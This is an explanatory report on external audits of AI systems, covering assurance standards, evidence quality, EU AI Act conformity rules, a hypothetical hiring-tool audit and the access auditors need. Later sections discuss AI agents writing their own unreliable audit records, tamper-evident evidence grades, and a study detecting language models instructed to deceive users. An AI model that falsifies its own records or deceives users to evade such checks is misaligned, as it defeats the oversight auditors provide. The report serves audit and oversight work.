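# External audits of AI systems: the evidence auditors accept and what an audit can establish

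## What an external AI audit is

In an external AI audit, an outside party examines an AI system or the company behind it, compares the evidence with stated criteria, and reports a conclusion that others can use. A company may commission one because a customer asks for it or a law requires it. Journalists and academics also audit systems uninvited. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, give the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which studied COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and found bias against defendants of colour.

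People apply the word "audit" to very different exercises. Verma and colleagues make independence part of the definition. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes its definition from a recent MIT Press book, which does not require independence and covers any rigorous, systematic evaluation of the claims or standards that apply to an AI system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares AI audits with those in aerospace, where an independent outsider works to a set standard and tests the whole system when the requirement concerns the whole system. It reviewed 58 publications from 2019 to 2024 and found large gaps between AI audits and those expectations. Nearly two thirds of the publications proposed an audit method or concept rather than applying an existing one.

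### The parts of an audit

A hypothetical firm of 15 people sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool runs on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text) that the firm rents from a much larger company. The firm changes the tool about 240 times a year, close to once every working day. Its contracts promise, "Before we release any change, we test whether the tool ranks men and women differently." An employer about to sign has no practical way to check whether the firm does this.

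Accountants have the most developed standards for checking such a statement on someone else's behalf. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers examinations of anything other than past financial results. Each one needs three separate parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. In the example, the three parties are the firm (the auditee), the employers (the intended readers) and the auditor. The auditee may hire and pay the auditor and may read the report, but it cannot be the only intended reader.

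The subject matter is the firm's release process, and the audit criteria are what the auditor judges it against. Criteria can come from a law, a published standard, a contract or a company's own code of conduct. The IAASB asks that they be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results. "Our tool is fair" is not reliable enough, because two auditors could measure fairness in different ways and disagree. The firm's promise to test before release is more reliable, but an auditor would still want the firm to write down what counts as a change and which test it means.

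Audit evidence is anything relevant to the criteria that the auditor can check. Here, it might be the test records for the year's changes and the auditor's own repeat of some of the tests. The auditor has to consider evidence that contradicts the firm's claim as well as evidence that supports it. Finally, the auditor must state a conclusion clearly, in writing, and keep it separate from any recommendations. An auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows.

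In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the company measures itself first and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. The example firm could state that it tested all 240 changes and ask an auditor to check that statement, or it could give the auditor its data to calculate how the tool ranks men and women. A good result in the first audit would not guarantee a good result in the second, because a firm can run every test it promised and still sell a tool that favours men.

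### Evaluations, consultancy reports and internal reviews

A model evaluation measures how a model behaves on a set of tests. Anyone can run one, including the people who built the model, and it can end in a score without any judgement about whether that score is good enough. An auditor may use the score as evidence. When a product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos would call that an "evaluation" or "assurance" and reserve "audit" for something more independent. "Assurance" is an awkward label for this, because accountants use it for the confidence that an independent opinion gives.

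Evaluations also tend to cover only the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of the measures proposed for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. The company that rents the language model to the example firm may have tested it thoroughly, but those tests don't show what happens once the firm has added its own instructions, scoring rules and applicant data.

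A consultant works for the client and agrees the scope with them. The report usually contains recommendations, and generally only the client uses it. The IAASB also distinguishes the agreed-upon procedures report, in which the accountant carries out checks that the client has approved and reports the factual findings without drawing a conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the auditor decides which checks to make and adds more if something unexpected turns up. Accountants who write consulting or agreed-upon procedures reports are supposed to avoid the words "audit", "assurance" and "review" where they could mislead. The IAASB's standards do not bind an AI consultancy that has not chosen to follow them, so a buyer should check who set a report's scope and whether it reaches a conclusion, rather than rely on its title.

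An internal review is carried out by the company's own staff, or by people who report to it, for its own use. Diakopoulos argues that its value to anyone else depends on how much power and independence the reviewing unit has. The distinction between an internal review and an external audit is not always sharp, because the IAASB accepts that the auditee and the reader can belong to the same organisation, as when a supervisory board wants a check on what the executive board has told it. But the auditor must still be a separate party from both.

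### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors can offer different degrees of confidence in the same claim. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, which the auditor expresses as a positive opinion. For the example firm, the opinion might read, "In our opinion, the company's statement that it tested every change before release during 2026 is, in all material respects, fairly stated." "Material" means important enough to affect a reader's decision, so the opinion allows for small errors in the statement.

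Limited assurance is a lower level, and its conclusion is worded negatively: "On the basis of the work described above, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement is materially wrong." The two sentences sound alike to a casual reader, but the second requires much less work. For reasonable assurance, the auditor has to assess the risks of error and examine the relevant controls, the steps a company follows to prevent or catch a failure. Asking staff about them is not enough. If the auditor intends to rely on a control, the auditor must also test its operating effectiveness, which means checking that it worked throughout the period and didn't just look sound on paper. For limited assurance, the auditor identifies where errors are likely, concentrates there, and investigates further only if something suggests that the claim is materially wrong.

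Limited assurance can range from raising readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", the minimum the IAASB requires, to giving nearly as much confidence as reasonable assurance. Because this range is wide, a limited assurance report must summarise the work done and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. The IAASB does not accept missing evidence as a reason for a company to switch from reasonable to limited assurance.

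Either kind of engagement can also produce an unfavorable result for the auditee. A qualified conclusion accepts the claim except for a stated problem, and an adverse conclusion rejects it. In a disclaimer, the auditor reaches no conclusion because the evidence was insufficient.

### Five kinds of audit a company may meet

**Certification of a management system.** ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks. A certification body, preferably one supervised by a national accreditation body, examines this management system and issues a certificate. The certificate is valid for a set time, subject to shorter surveillance audits. Because it covers how the organisation works, the example firm could earn one even if nobody outside the firm has measured how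 its tool ranks applicants.

In an **attestation report**, an accountant gives a signed opinion on a claim by a company's management. SOC 2, the usual form in the United States, covers controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A licensed accounting firm examines either the design of those controls on a given date (Type 1) or both their design and their operation over a period (Type 2). None of the five subjects deals directly with bias, so the promise about testing men and women would fit more naturally under ISAE 3000, which can cover almost any subject with suitable criteria. Practitioners who are not accountants may also use it if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. The American term "attestation engagement" can mislead, because CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, defines it to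 include agreed-upon procedures, which the IAASB does not count as assurance.

In a **measured-outcome audit required by law**, the auditor calculates a system's outcomes for different groups of people. The best-known example is New York City's law on automated hiring tools. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios (one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often), and the employer publishes a summary of the results.

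**Product conformity assessment.** Under the EU AI Act, either the provider or a notified body must check that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated to do these checks, and only its assessment is an external audit. After the check, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. If a notified body took part, it also issues a certificate.

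**Audit of a frontier developer's safety practices.** The auditor examines whether a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, follows its published safety framework and the law, and whether its internal controls work. According to the law firm Cooley, an Illinois act will require a yearly audit of this kind from 2028, by an expert third party free of specified conflicts of interest. The public will get a redacted report, and the state authorities will also get a report. The act covers only developers with revenues above $500 million, so it excludes the example firm but may cover the company that rents it a model.

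### Who needs an outside assessor in the EU

The AI Act does not require notified bodies to evaluate hiring and education systems before deployment, although many accounts leave the impression that every high-risk system must pass an outside assessment. Verma and colleagues, for example, write that notified bodies are responsible for evaluating systems for hiring, grading and school admissions before deployment, but elsewhere in the same chapter they limit the role of notified bodies to "certain cases".

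Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which the use of AI can count as high-risk. The first is biometrics, such as face recognition. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises the other seven as critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Under the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 43*, on conformity assessment, providers of systems in those seven areas follow a procedure called internal control, which does not involve a notified body. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to these systems, but must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

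Under the Act, internal control consists of three checks, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, compares the system's technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk AI, and confirms that it designed and developed the system in line with that documentation. Because the provider assesses its own work, internal control lacks the separate parties that an audit needs.

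An outside assessor can be involved in two cases, one of which is biometrics. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, which is the outside assessor. The notified body is compulsory if the provider has applied the standards only in part, or if the standards do not exist and the Commission has issued no common specifications in their place. Since the standards are late, the compulsory route could matter more than the drafters expected.

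The other is AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, which already have their own EU safety laws. The provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote only the paragraph of Article 43 that covers these products. The new text clarifies that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system as a safety component. If a manufacturer may avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards for the product, it must also apply standards or common specifications covering the AI requirements.

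The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only once its design changes significantly, which may happen soon at a firm that makes 240 changes a year.

The example firm's tool falls in the employment area. When the rules apply to it, the firm itself will assess the tool, sign the declaration and apply the CE mark. An employer who wants an outside opinion will have to ask for one, and the firm will have to commission it separately.

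## What evidence an auditor will accept

An auditor cannot base an opinion on the example firm's word that it tests every change. Accountants have detailed standards on what counts as good enough evidence. The main international one is ISA 500, which the IAASB wrote for audits of company accounts. *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), reproduces it with small local changes. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 1105*, issued by their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) applies the same ideas to other kinds of claim. Its attestation standards also use the terms "sufficiency" and "appropriateness" of evidence, according to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*.

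### Relevance, reliability and sufficiency

Evidence is relevant if it bears on the exact point the auditor is checking, and this can depend on where the auditor starts. The XRB gives the example of unpaid bills. An auditor who suspects that a company has recorded too many can check the recorded bills, but one who suspects that some are missing has to look elsewhere, for instance at later payments and suppliers' statements. Similarly, an auditor can use the example firm's folder of bias tests to check whether those tests are genuine, but not to find changes that nobody tested. To find those, the auditor has to start from the list of releases and look for a test of each one.

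Reliability is how far the auditor can trust the evidence, given where it came from and how the auditor obtained it. Accountants call the combination of relevance and reliability the quality, or "appropriateness", of evidence.

Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher, and less when the evidence is better. But under both standards, collecting more evidence does not make up for poor quality. If all 15 employees say the tests took place, the auditor still has only spoken assurances.

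Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), better known as ISO 19011, evidence need only be relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable, so even an employee's statement can count if the auditor can check it. The guidelines are mainly for internal audits and for companies that audit their suppliers. Certification bodies must meet a separate standard but can use ISO 19011 as additional guidance.

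Accounting bodies are revising their auditing standards. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, summarises the draft of a new ISA 500. Auditors must now "consider" whether information is relevant and reliable. Under the draft they would have to evaluate it against whichever of these attributes matter in the circumstances: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. They would also have to obtain evidence of reliability, by testing the company's controls over the information or in some other way. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets late 2027 for the final text, which would take effect about 18 months later. The AICPA is revising its attestation standards too, with a proposed start date of June 2029, according to Accounting Today's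 *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*.

### From a spoken assurance to the auditor's own test

The standards give general rules about reliability rather than a ranked list. Evidence from an independent, knowledgeable source is usually better than evidence from inside the company, a written record is better than a spoken one, and what auditors learn directly is better than what they infer. The table applies these rules to the firm's promise, starting with the weakest evidence.

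| Kind of evidence | Example at the firm | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken assurance | An engineer says that the team always runs the test | It comes from the company, depends on memory and leaves no record |
| Undated policy | A page on bias testing in the staff handbook | It is in writing, but does not show when the rule took effect or whether anyone followed it |
| Dated document from the time | A release note that gives the test result | Someone wrote it close to the event, though staff may have been careless or edited it since |
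| System record | The release log and the raw test output | Software creates it every time, so staff do not choose what to include, but its value depends on who can edit it |
| Outside confirmation | The company that hosts the tool sends its release log straight to the auditor | The source has little stake in the result, and the firm never handles the record |
| Re-performance | The auditor runs the bias test again | The auditor sees the result directly |

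The PCAOB does not accept company staff's answers by themselves as support for a conclusion that a control works. ISA 500 takes nearly the same position. A spoken assurance is still useful because it shows the auditor where to look and may expose a problem.

The ranking has exceptions. The XRB notes that an independent source may be unreliable if it does not know the subject. A system log that any engineer can edit may be less reliable than a careful note written at the time. Copies are also weaker evidence than originals, so an auditor will prefer exporting results from the testing system to accepting a screenshot.

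The standards do not rank the last two rows against each other, and the two are evidence of different things. If the auditor repeats a test from March and gets the same result, that supports the result but does not show that the firm ran the test before the release. The hosting company's log can establish when the release happened but contains nothing about bias, so an auditor would want both. Watching an engineer run the test is also direct evidence, but only about that occasion, and people may take more care when an auditor is present.

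Evidence is usually more convincing when different sources agree. When they conflict, the auditor has to find out why and consider what else the conflict affects. Missing information can also count as evidence, as when managers refuse to confirm in writing something they have said aloud.

### The records an AI auditor asks for

Two published lists show what evidence an auditor is likely to request. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* lists the documents that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, requests before it visits an organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) for auditors of companies that build products on AI models, as the example firm does. The first list focuses more on privacy and the second on security,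 so an auditor of hiring tools would have to adapt both.

The auditor starts with an inventory of the system. The ICO asks for technical specifications, registers of hardware and software, and diagrams of how data moves. The example firm's inventory would include the language model and its version, the instructions the firm gives the model, and the scoring rules. Without the inventory, the auditor cannot tell which parts of the tool could change, or whether the firm's list of changes covers them all.

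Data provenance records show where data came from and what happened to it. The ICO asks for a map of the data supply chain. If people labelled the data, it also asks for the labelling process, the quality checks and any contracts with outside labellers. For the example firm, the most important data may be the CVs in its own bias test. If those CVs are all for office jobs, the test is weak evidence about how the tool ranks nurses or drivers.

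Risk assessments should show which risks the company identified and when. The ICO's list includes data protection impact assessments, risk registers and documented decisions about trade-offs. Auditors following the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines also check whether a significant change or a new risk led to another independent assessment.

The auditor needs both the plan for a test and its results. The ICO asks for test plans and evidence of the outcomes for both discrimination and statistical accuracy. A dated plan shows that the firm chose its measure before it saw the numbers. The auditor will also want the raw results, because they can't recalculate an average from a chart.

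Release approvals and logs help an auditor connect the tests to the version customers used. The ICO requests the product release process and change management logs. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to sample real artefacts, such as change approvals for AI-related releases and code review records, and to look for logs that record each release's version number. The ICO also asks for retention and destruction schedules, which are worth reading early because they show which logs the company will soon delete.

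Incident records cover what went wrong and what the company did about it. The ICO asks for the log of data breaches. For problems that an earlier audit found, the Cloud Security Alliance expects a plan with dates, an owner, a status and proof of completion. If a firm makes 240 changes in a year and logs no incidents, the log may be accurate, but an auditor would probably compare it with customer complaints.

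If the company relies on people to check the AI's output, the auditor needs evidence that they check it. The ICO requests the plan for testing human review and the resulting reports. For a hiring tool, useful records would include how often recruiters departed from the ranking and whether they looked at applicants near the bottom.

Supplier contracts matter because the example firm does not control the model it rents. The ICO asks for the contracts (with sensitive parts redacted if necessary), the checks the company made on each supplier, and any bias test results it received when it bought the product. The contract may also show whether the supplier has to give notice before changing the model. If the supplier does not have to give notice, the tool could change even when the firm has not released an update.

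A firm of 15 people is unlikely to keep separate documents for the reason for a change, the risk assessment, the test result and the approval. It might record them all in one ticket in its task-tracking software. An auditor can accept this as evidence if the ticket has reliable dates and shows who wrote what.

### A control that exists and a control that worked

A written rule that an engineer must run the bias test before each release shows that the control exists. An auditor could confirm this in an afternoon by reading the rule and watching one release. The firm needs evidence from throughout the year to show that the control worked all year, which accountants call operating effectiveness.

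AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, which accompanies the Australian standard on assurance over controls, describes how a company sets up an effective control. The company identifies what it wants to achieve and what could prevent that, designs and introduces a control to address the risk, and monitors whether the control keeps working throughout the period. Monitoring is easy to neglect in a small firm where everyone assumes that someone else is checking.

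PCAOB's *AS 2201* recognises that in some audits of smaller companies' accounts, the auditor can rely little on the company's controls and check the figures more extensively instead. This option does not help the example firm, because its promise to employers is about the control itself.

Evidence that a control worked is difficult or impossible to produce afterwards. The firm promises to test a version before releasing it. If it restores the March version and tests it in January, it will learn how that version ranks men and women, but not whether anyone tested it in March. If the firm introduced the control in September, an honest claim would cover only September to December.

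Some records are also kept only for a limited time. The XRB notes that auditors may have to ask a company to retain electronic information, or do their work while that information is still available. If the hosting company deletes its release logs after 90 days, an auditor who arrives in January will find logs only from October onward.

A firm that finds a gap in its records may be tempted to write the missing document. If the firm labels it as a reconstruction, the auditor will treat it as a written recollection, which is weak evidence but not dishonest. Putting a false date on it is much more serious, because that gives the auditor reason to doubt every other record the firm has supplied.

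The firm therefore has to decide, before the audit period begins, what to keep. It can have the testing software save the raw results, the version number and the time to a file after every run. The software could also send a digital fingerprint of the file to an outside timestamping service. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. This would show that the file existed on that day and has not changed since, but not that the test was any good.

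### One claim, from the list of changes to the opinion

Suppose the firm's managers sign this statement: "During 2026, every change was tested for bias before release." The auditor will want the claim in writing. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an older American attestation standard, an accountant without a written claim may still report on the subject but should restrict who can use the report. A restricted report would be of little use to a firm that wants to show it to employers. The firm and the figures below are hypothetical.

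First, the auditor and the firm agree on what the terms mean. A change is any new version of the code, the instructions to the language model, the scoring rules or the model itself. The test uses 400 pairs of invented CVs, with the CVs in each pair identical except for the name and other signs of the applicant's sex. The tool scores each CV out of 100, and if the average scores for men and women differ by more than one point, the firm holds the release. A second employee must review the result and approve the release.

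The auditor uses these rules to write down what a properly tested change looks like. The change must have a test file that has 800 scores and refers to the version the firm released, and both the test and the approval must come before the release. If a change fails any of these requirements, the auditor records a deviation.

The auditor then needs a complete list of changes. The firm supplies a spreadsheet with 238 entries, but the hosting company's log, which the auditor obtains directly, contains 240 releases. The two missing from the spreadsheet are urgent weekend fixes. A sample drawn from the spreadsheet could not have included them, yet a rushed fix is the kind of change that might skip a test. The auditor examines both and finds that the firm tested one in time but tested the other on Monday, two days after its release.

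An auditor cannot judge the other 238 changes from two that looked risky, so the auditor picks 25 of the 238 at random and only then tells the firm which files to produce. Even if the files show that all 25 were tested, a few of the remaining 213 could still be untested.

One of the 25 is change 105, which went live on Tuesday 9 June. Its file is complete.

| Evidence for change 105 | What it contains | How the auditor checks it |
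|---|---|---|
| Release record | The new version went live at 16:20 | Against the hosting company's log |
| Test file | 800 scores from a test between 14:05 and 14:31 | The version number matches the release, and the model supplier's usage records show 800 requests at that time |
| Result | An average score of 61.3 for men and 61.1 for women | The auditor recalculates both averages from the 800 scores |
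| Approval | A second employee approved the release at 15:10 | Access records show that this employee opened the result at 15:04 |
| Repeated test | An average score of 61.2 for men and 61.1 for women | Against the firm's result, within a margin that the auditor set in advance |

The auditor needs a margin because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Repeating all 25 tests would take time, so the auditor repeats five and recalculates the results of the other 20. The auditor can repeat a test only if the firm has kept the old version of its tool and the supplier still offers the old version of the model. Otherwise, the auditor has to rely on the raw scores from the original tests.

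Change 151, which went live on 17 August, has no test file. The engineer on duty says that she ran the test and that it passed. That is a spoken assurance, so the auditor looks for other evidence. The supplier's records contain no requests from that afternoon. A record of 800 requests would have supported her account, although the result would still be missing. The firm offers to test the old version now. This could reassure employers who used it, but the auditor still has to count change 151 as released without a test.

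The auditor next checks whether this was a single lapse. The release log and the test files use the same version numbers, so the auditor can write a short script to match all 240 releases with their files. The PCAOB mentions automation as a reason to examine every item instead of a sample. The script finds two more releases with no test file, both from the same fortnight in August, when the engineer who usually ran the tests was on holiday. Together with the late weekend test, that makes four deviations. The other 236 releases each have a test file from before the release, but the auditor has closely examined only a sample of these files.

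The firm claimed to test every change, but it missed four out of 240, and an employer that shortlisted people in August was using a version that nobody had tested. The exceptions are less than 2% of the total and might not matter if the firm had claimed to test "nearly all" changes. The simplest solution is for the firm to correct its statement and list the four exceptions. The auditor can then give a clean opinion on the corrected statement, which is also more useful to employers than the original. If the firm refuses, the auditor would probably issue a qualified conclusion that names the exceptions, or an adverse one if they undermine the claim as a whole.

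If the firm had deleted all its test files from before October, the auditor might have been unable to reach any conclusion about the full year. If the firm had handed over the missing August file the day after the auditor asked for it, with a creation date of that morning, the auditor would have had to investigate whether the other files were authentic.

### The company's own tests and its suppliers' reports

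Most of the evidence in this example comes from tests that the firm ran. An auditor can use such tests, but only after checking that the information is accurate, complete and detailed enough for the purpose. For change 105, the auditor had the raw scores, could match them to the released version, and repeated the test. If the firm had supplied only a slide reading "no significant bias found", the auditor could not have made any of these checks.

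The auditor must also consider who designed the test. Under ISA 500, the auditor looks at the competence and objectivity of experts whose work a company uses, and at how much influence managers have over them. According to the XRB, an expert the company employs cannot ordinarily count as more objective than any other employee. An outside consultant may be more independent, but the auditor should read the contract to see what the company asked for. The auditor must also judge whether the method and data suit the claim, since a competent and honest expert can still run a test that has little to do with the jobs employers are filling.

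For the rented model, the firm will probably offer its supplier's SOC 2 report, which is useful because another auditor has examined controls at a company the firm cannot inspect. The auditor first needs to check whether the copy is genuine. When a company passes on electronic information from outside, PCAOB (2025) requires the auditor to understand where it came from, and to test either whether the company altered it or the controls over how the company handled it. This rule covers audits of accounts for financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The easiest way to check a SOC 2 report may be to get a copy directly from the supplier.

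The auditor then checks what the report covers. A Type 1 report provides no evidence that the controls operated, and a Type 2 report whose period ends in September provides none about October to December. The report may cover a different service from the one the firm rents, and the other auditor may have found exceptions. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check whether AI-specific risks were in scope.

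Even a good SOC 2 report leaves out most of what employers want to know, because it doesn't cover bias or anything the firm added to the model. These reports also commonly assume that customers run certain controls, such as limiting which staff have access. In the worked example, the SOC 2 report could help in one small way, by supporting the claim that the supplier's usage records, which the auditor used to check when the test was run, come from a system with effective controls.

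### Records that the audited AI writes

Suppose the firm gives its testing to an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps without supervision. The agent runs the bias test, reads the scores and adds "Bias test passed" to the release record. In a conventional log, a fixed program records an event every time it happens. The agent's entry is closer to a spoken assurance, because the agent composes it and could be wrong about whether the test finished or what the scores were. The auditor should compare the entry with records the agent cannot edit, such as the supplier's usage records and raw scores saved by a separate program.

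*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes a formal protocol that sorts such evidence into four grades, according to who could have altered a record without anyone noticing.

| Grade | Kind of record | Tampering that the auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs under the control of the AI's provider or operator | Changes by the agent |
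| 2 | Signed records in a log that an outside party witnesses | Also later changes by the operator, host or provider |
| 3 | Records from protected hardware that can prove which code ran | Also records that the provider invented before they entered the log |

At grade 2, software combines the fingerprints of all the records into one short code, and an outside witness keeps a copy. If somebody later rewrites a record, the recomputed code will not match the witness's copy. At grade 3, the AI runs in a part of the processor that its operator cannot alter, and the hardware signs a statement of which program it ran. The signed statement would prove that this program produced the record, but not that the program worked correctly. Even grade 3 offers no protection if someone has compromised the hardware.

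An audit's evidence grade is the lowest grade of any record that its conclusion depends on. The file for change 105 would get grade 1 at best, because the firm's managers could rewrite the test results. The hosting company's log would also get grade 1, although accounting standards would give it credit for coming from a source with no reason to lie. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider only who could have changed the record undetected.

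A record can also be genuine but incomplete. In one reported case, a company kept a register of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of each page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. A signature on such a record would be valid, but a reader could easily mistake the record for evidence about the whole page. The protocol therefore requires each important record to show whether the observation finished, what it covers and what it excludes. If a bias test stopped after 500 of the 800 CVs, its record would have to show that.

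The full protocol also grades who controls the auditor and how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Shared technology matters if the auditor uses AI too, because two systems built on the same model may overlook the same faults. If n AI reviewers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent opinions, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

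Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a particular fault. Two independent reviewers would both miss it 1% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.44, this rises to about 5%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would help less than adding one that works differently, such as a simple program with fixed rules or a person who repeats the check.

These grades are a proposal, and the percentages in the paper come from a mathematical model rather than real audits. In the best-known result, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and ordinary provider logs. It finds and reports 5.9% of the faults in two of the four categories, and none in the other two. The 5.9% depends on values Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary those values. The zeros follow from their assumption that those faults leave no trace in ordinary logs. They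 describe their suggested minimum grades for high-risk systems as placeholders until someone plants known faults in real agents and measures how many an audit catches.

Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the protocol for agents that act with little supervision. They write that a program needs only a conventional audit if it scores applications and a person makes the decisions. The example firm's ranking tool is close to that description if recruiters really do make the decisions, so the protocol would apply mainly to the agent that runs its tests.

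## How much of the system the auditor must see

The access an auditor needs depends on which claim the audit report has to support. An auditor can confirm that the example firm ran its bias test on 9 June without knowing what happens inside the language model. Some claims are harder to check from outside, such as that a model has no hidden tendency to favour certain users, or that the answers a company showed the auditor are the ones its customers get.

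### From outputs to the people who built the model

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets through training. The model processes a user's text in layers, each of which produces intermediate values called activations, and then calculates a probability for each possible next word. An ordinary user sees only the finished text, but a developer can let an auditor see more.

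| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it can answer about a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Send inputs and read the responses | Do men and women with matching CVs get different scores? |
| Output probabilities (a form of grey-box) | Also see how probable each possible response was | Was a rejected applicant close to being accepted? |
| Activations and weights (white-box) | Also examine the model's internal workings and retrain copies of it | Do the activations reveal an applicant's sex, even if the scores look equal? |
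| Documents, data and staff | Read records, inspect training data and interview employees | What did the company know about a problem before release? |

Testing outputs shows how the system treats the inputs the auditor tried. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because the results show how the actual system behaves. A document about the system may be out of date or describe a different version.

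An auditor who can see a model's output probabilities needs fewer queries. For example, a model might answer "shortlist" for two applicants, with a probability of 51% for one and 99% for the other. An auditor who sees only the answers would have to repeat both questions many times to discover the difference. Access to output probabilities is called grey-box, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also use the term for limited access to activations. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see rather than rely on the label.

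An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations can investigate how the model reaches its answers. The auditor can also retrain a copy on a few new examples, which can bring out abilities that the developer tried to suppress. This matters most for models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, because the auditor wants to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed. For the same reason, an auditor may ask for a version without the safeguards.

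Access to documents, data and staff is separate from access to the model, since a company could share all its files and still refuse to let auditors test the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists board minutes, incident reports, decision logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and staff interviews. Auditors need this kind of access to establish whether a company followed its own procedures.

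Auditors also need access for long enough to do useful work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations of a model, but Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but will struggle to design new ones or repeat those that fail.

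More access does not always give a better view of what happens to users. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss.

### Three simulated audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of access with that of more queries and more computing power. They simulated three audits. In each one, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job with the information it received. They varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the probe (their measure of computing power), and ran each combination 64 times.

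Researchers tested how accurately a probe could estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups. A gap of 0 means equal treatment, and a gap of 1 means that the model accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories, on artificial data. For each model, the probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for medium-sized and large probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

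This is expected, because a fairness gap is calculated from outputs. The auditor's main problem is having too few outputs to average. With 100 queries and a large probe, the outputs alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

Access mattered much more when the probe had to decide whether a developer had reported a model's genuine response to a query. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.50 is no better than chance.

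With only yes-or-no outputs, the probe's AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance, and neither more queries nor more computing power helped. A plausible "yes" doesn't show where it came from. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The internal layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. This brings the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor with all this access would often be wrong about a single answer. With access beyond yes-or-no outputs, extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

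Auditors of commercial products can submit some of the same questions to the product through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those the company supplied. The simulation did not include this simpler option.

For the last task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used four publicly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive the user and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answered correctly. They gave the probe the user's question and the reply, but not the instruction to deceive.
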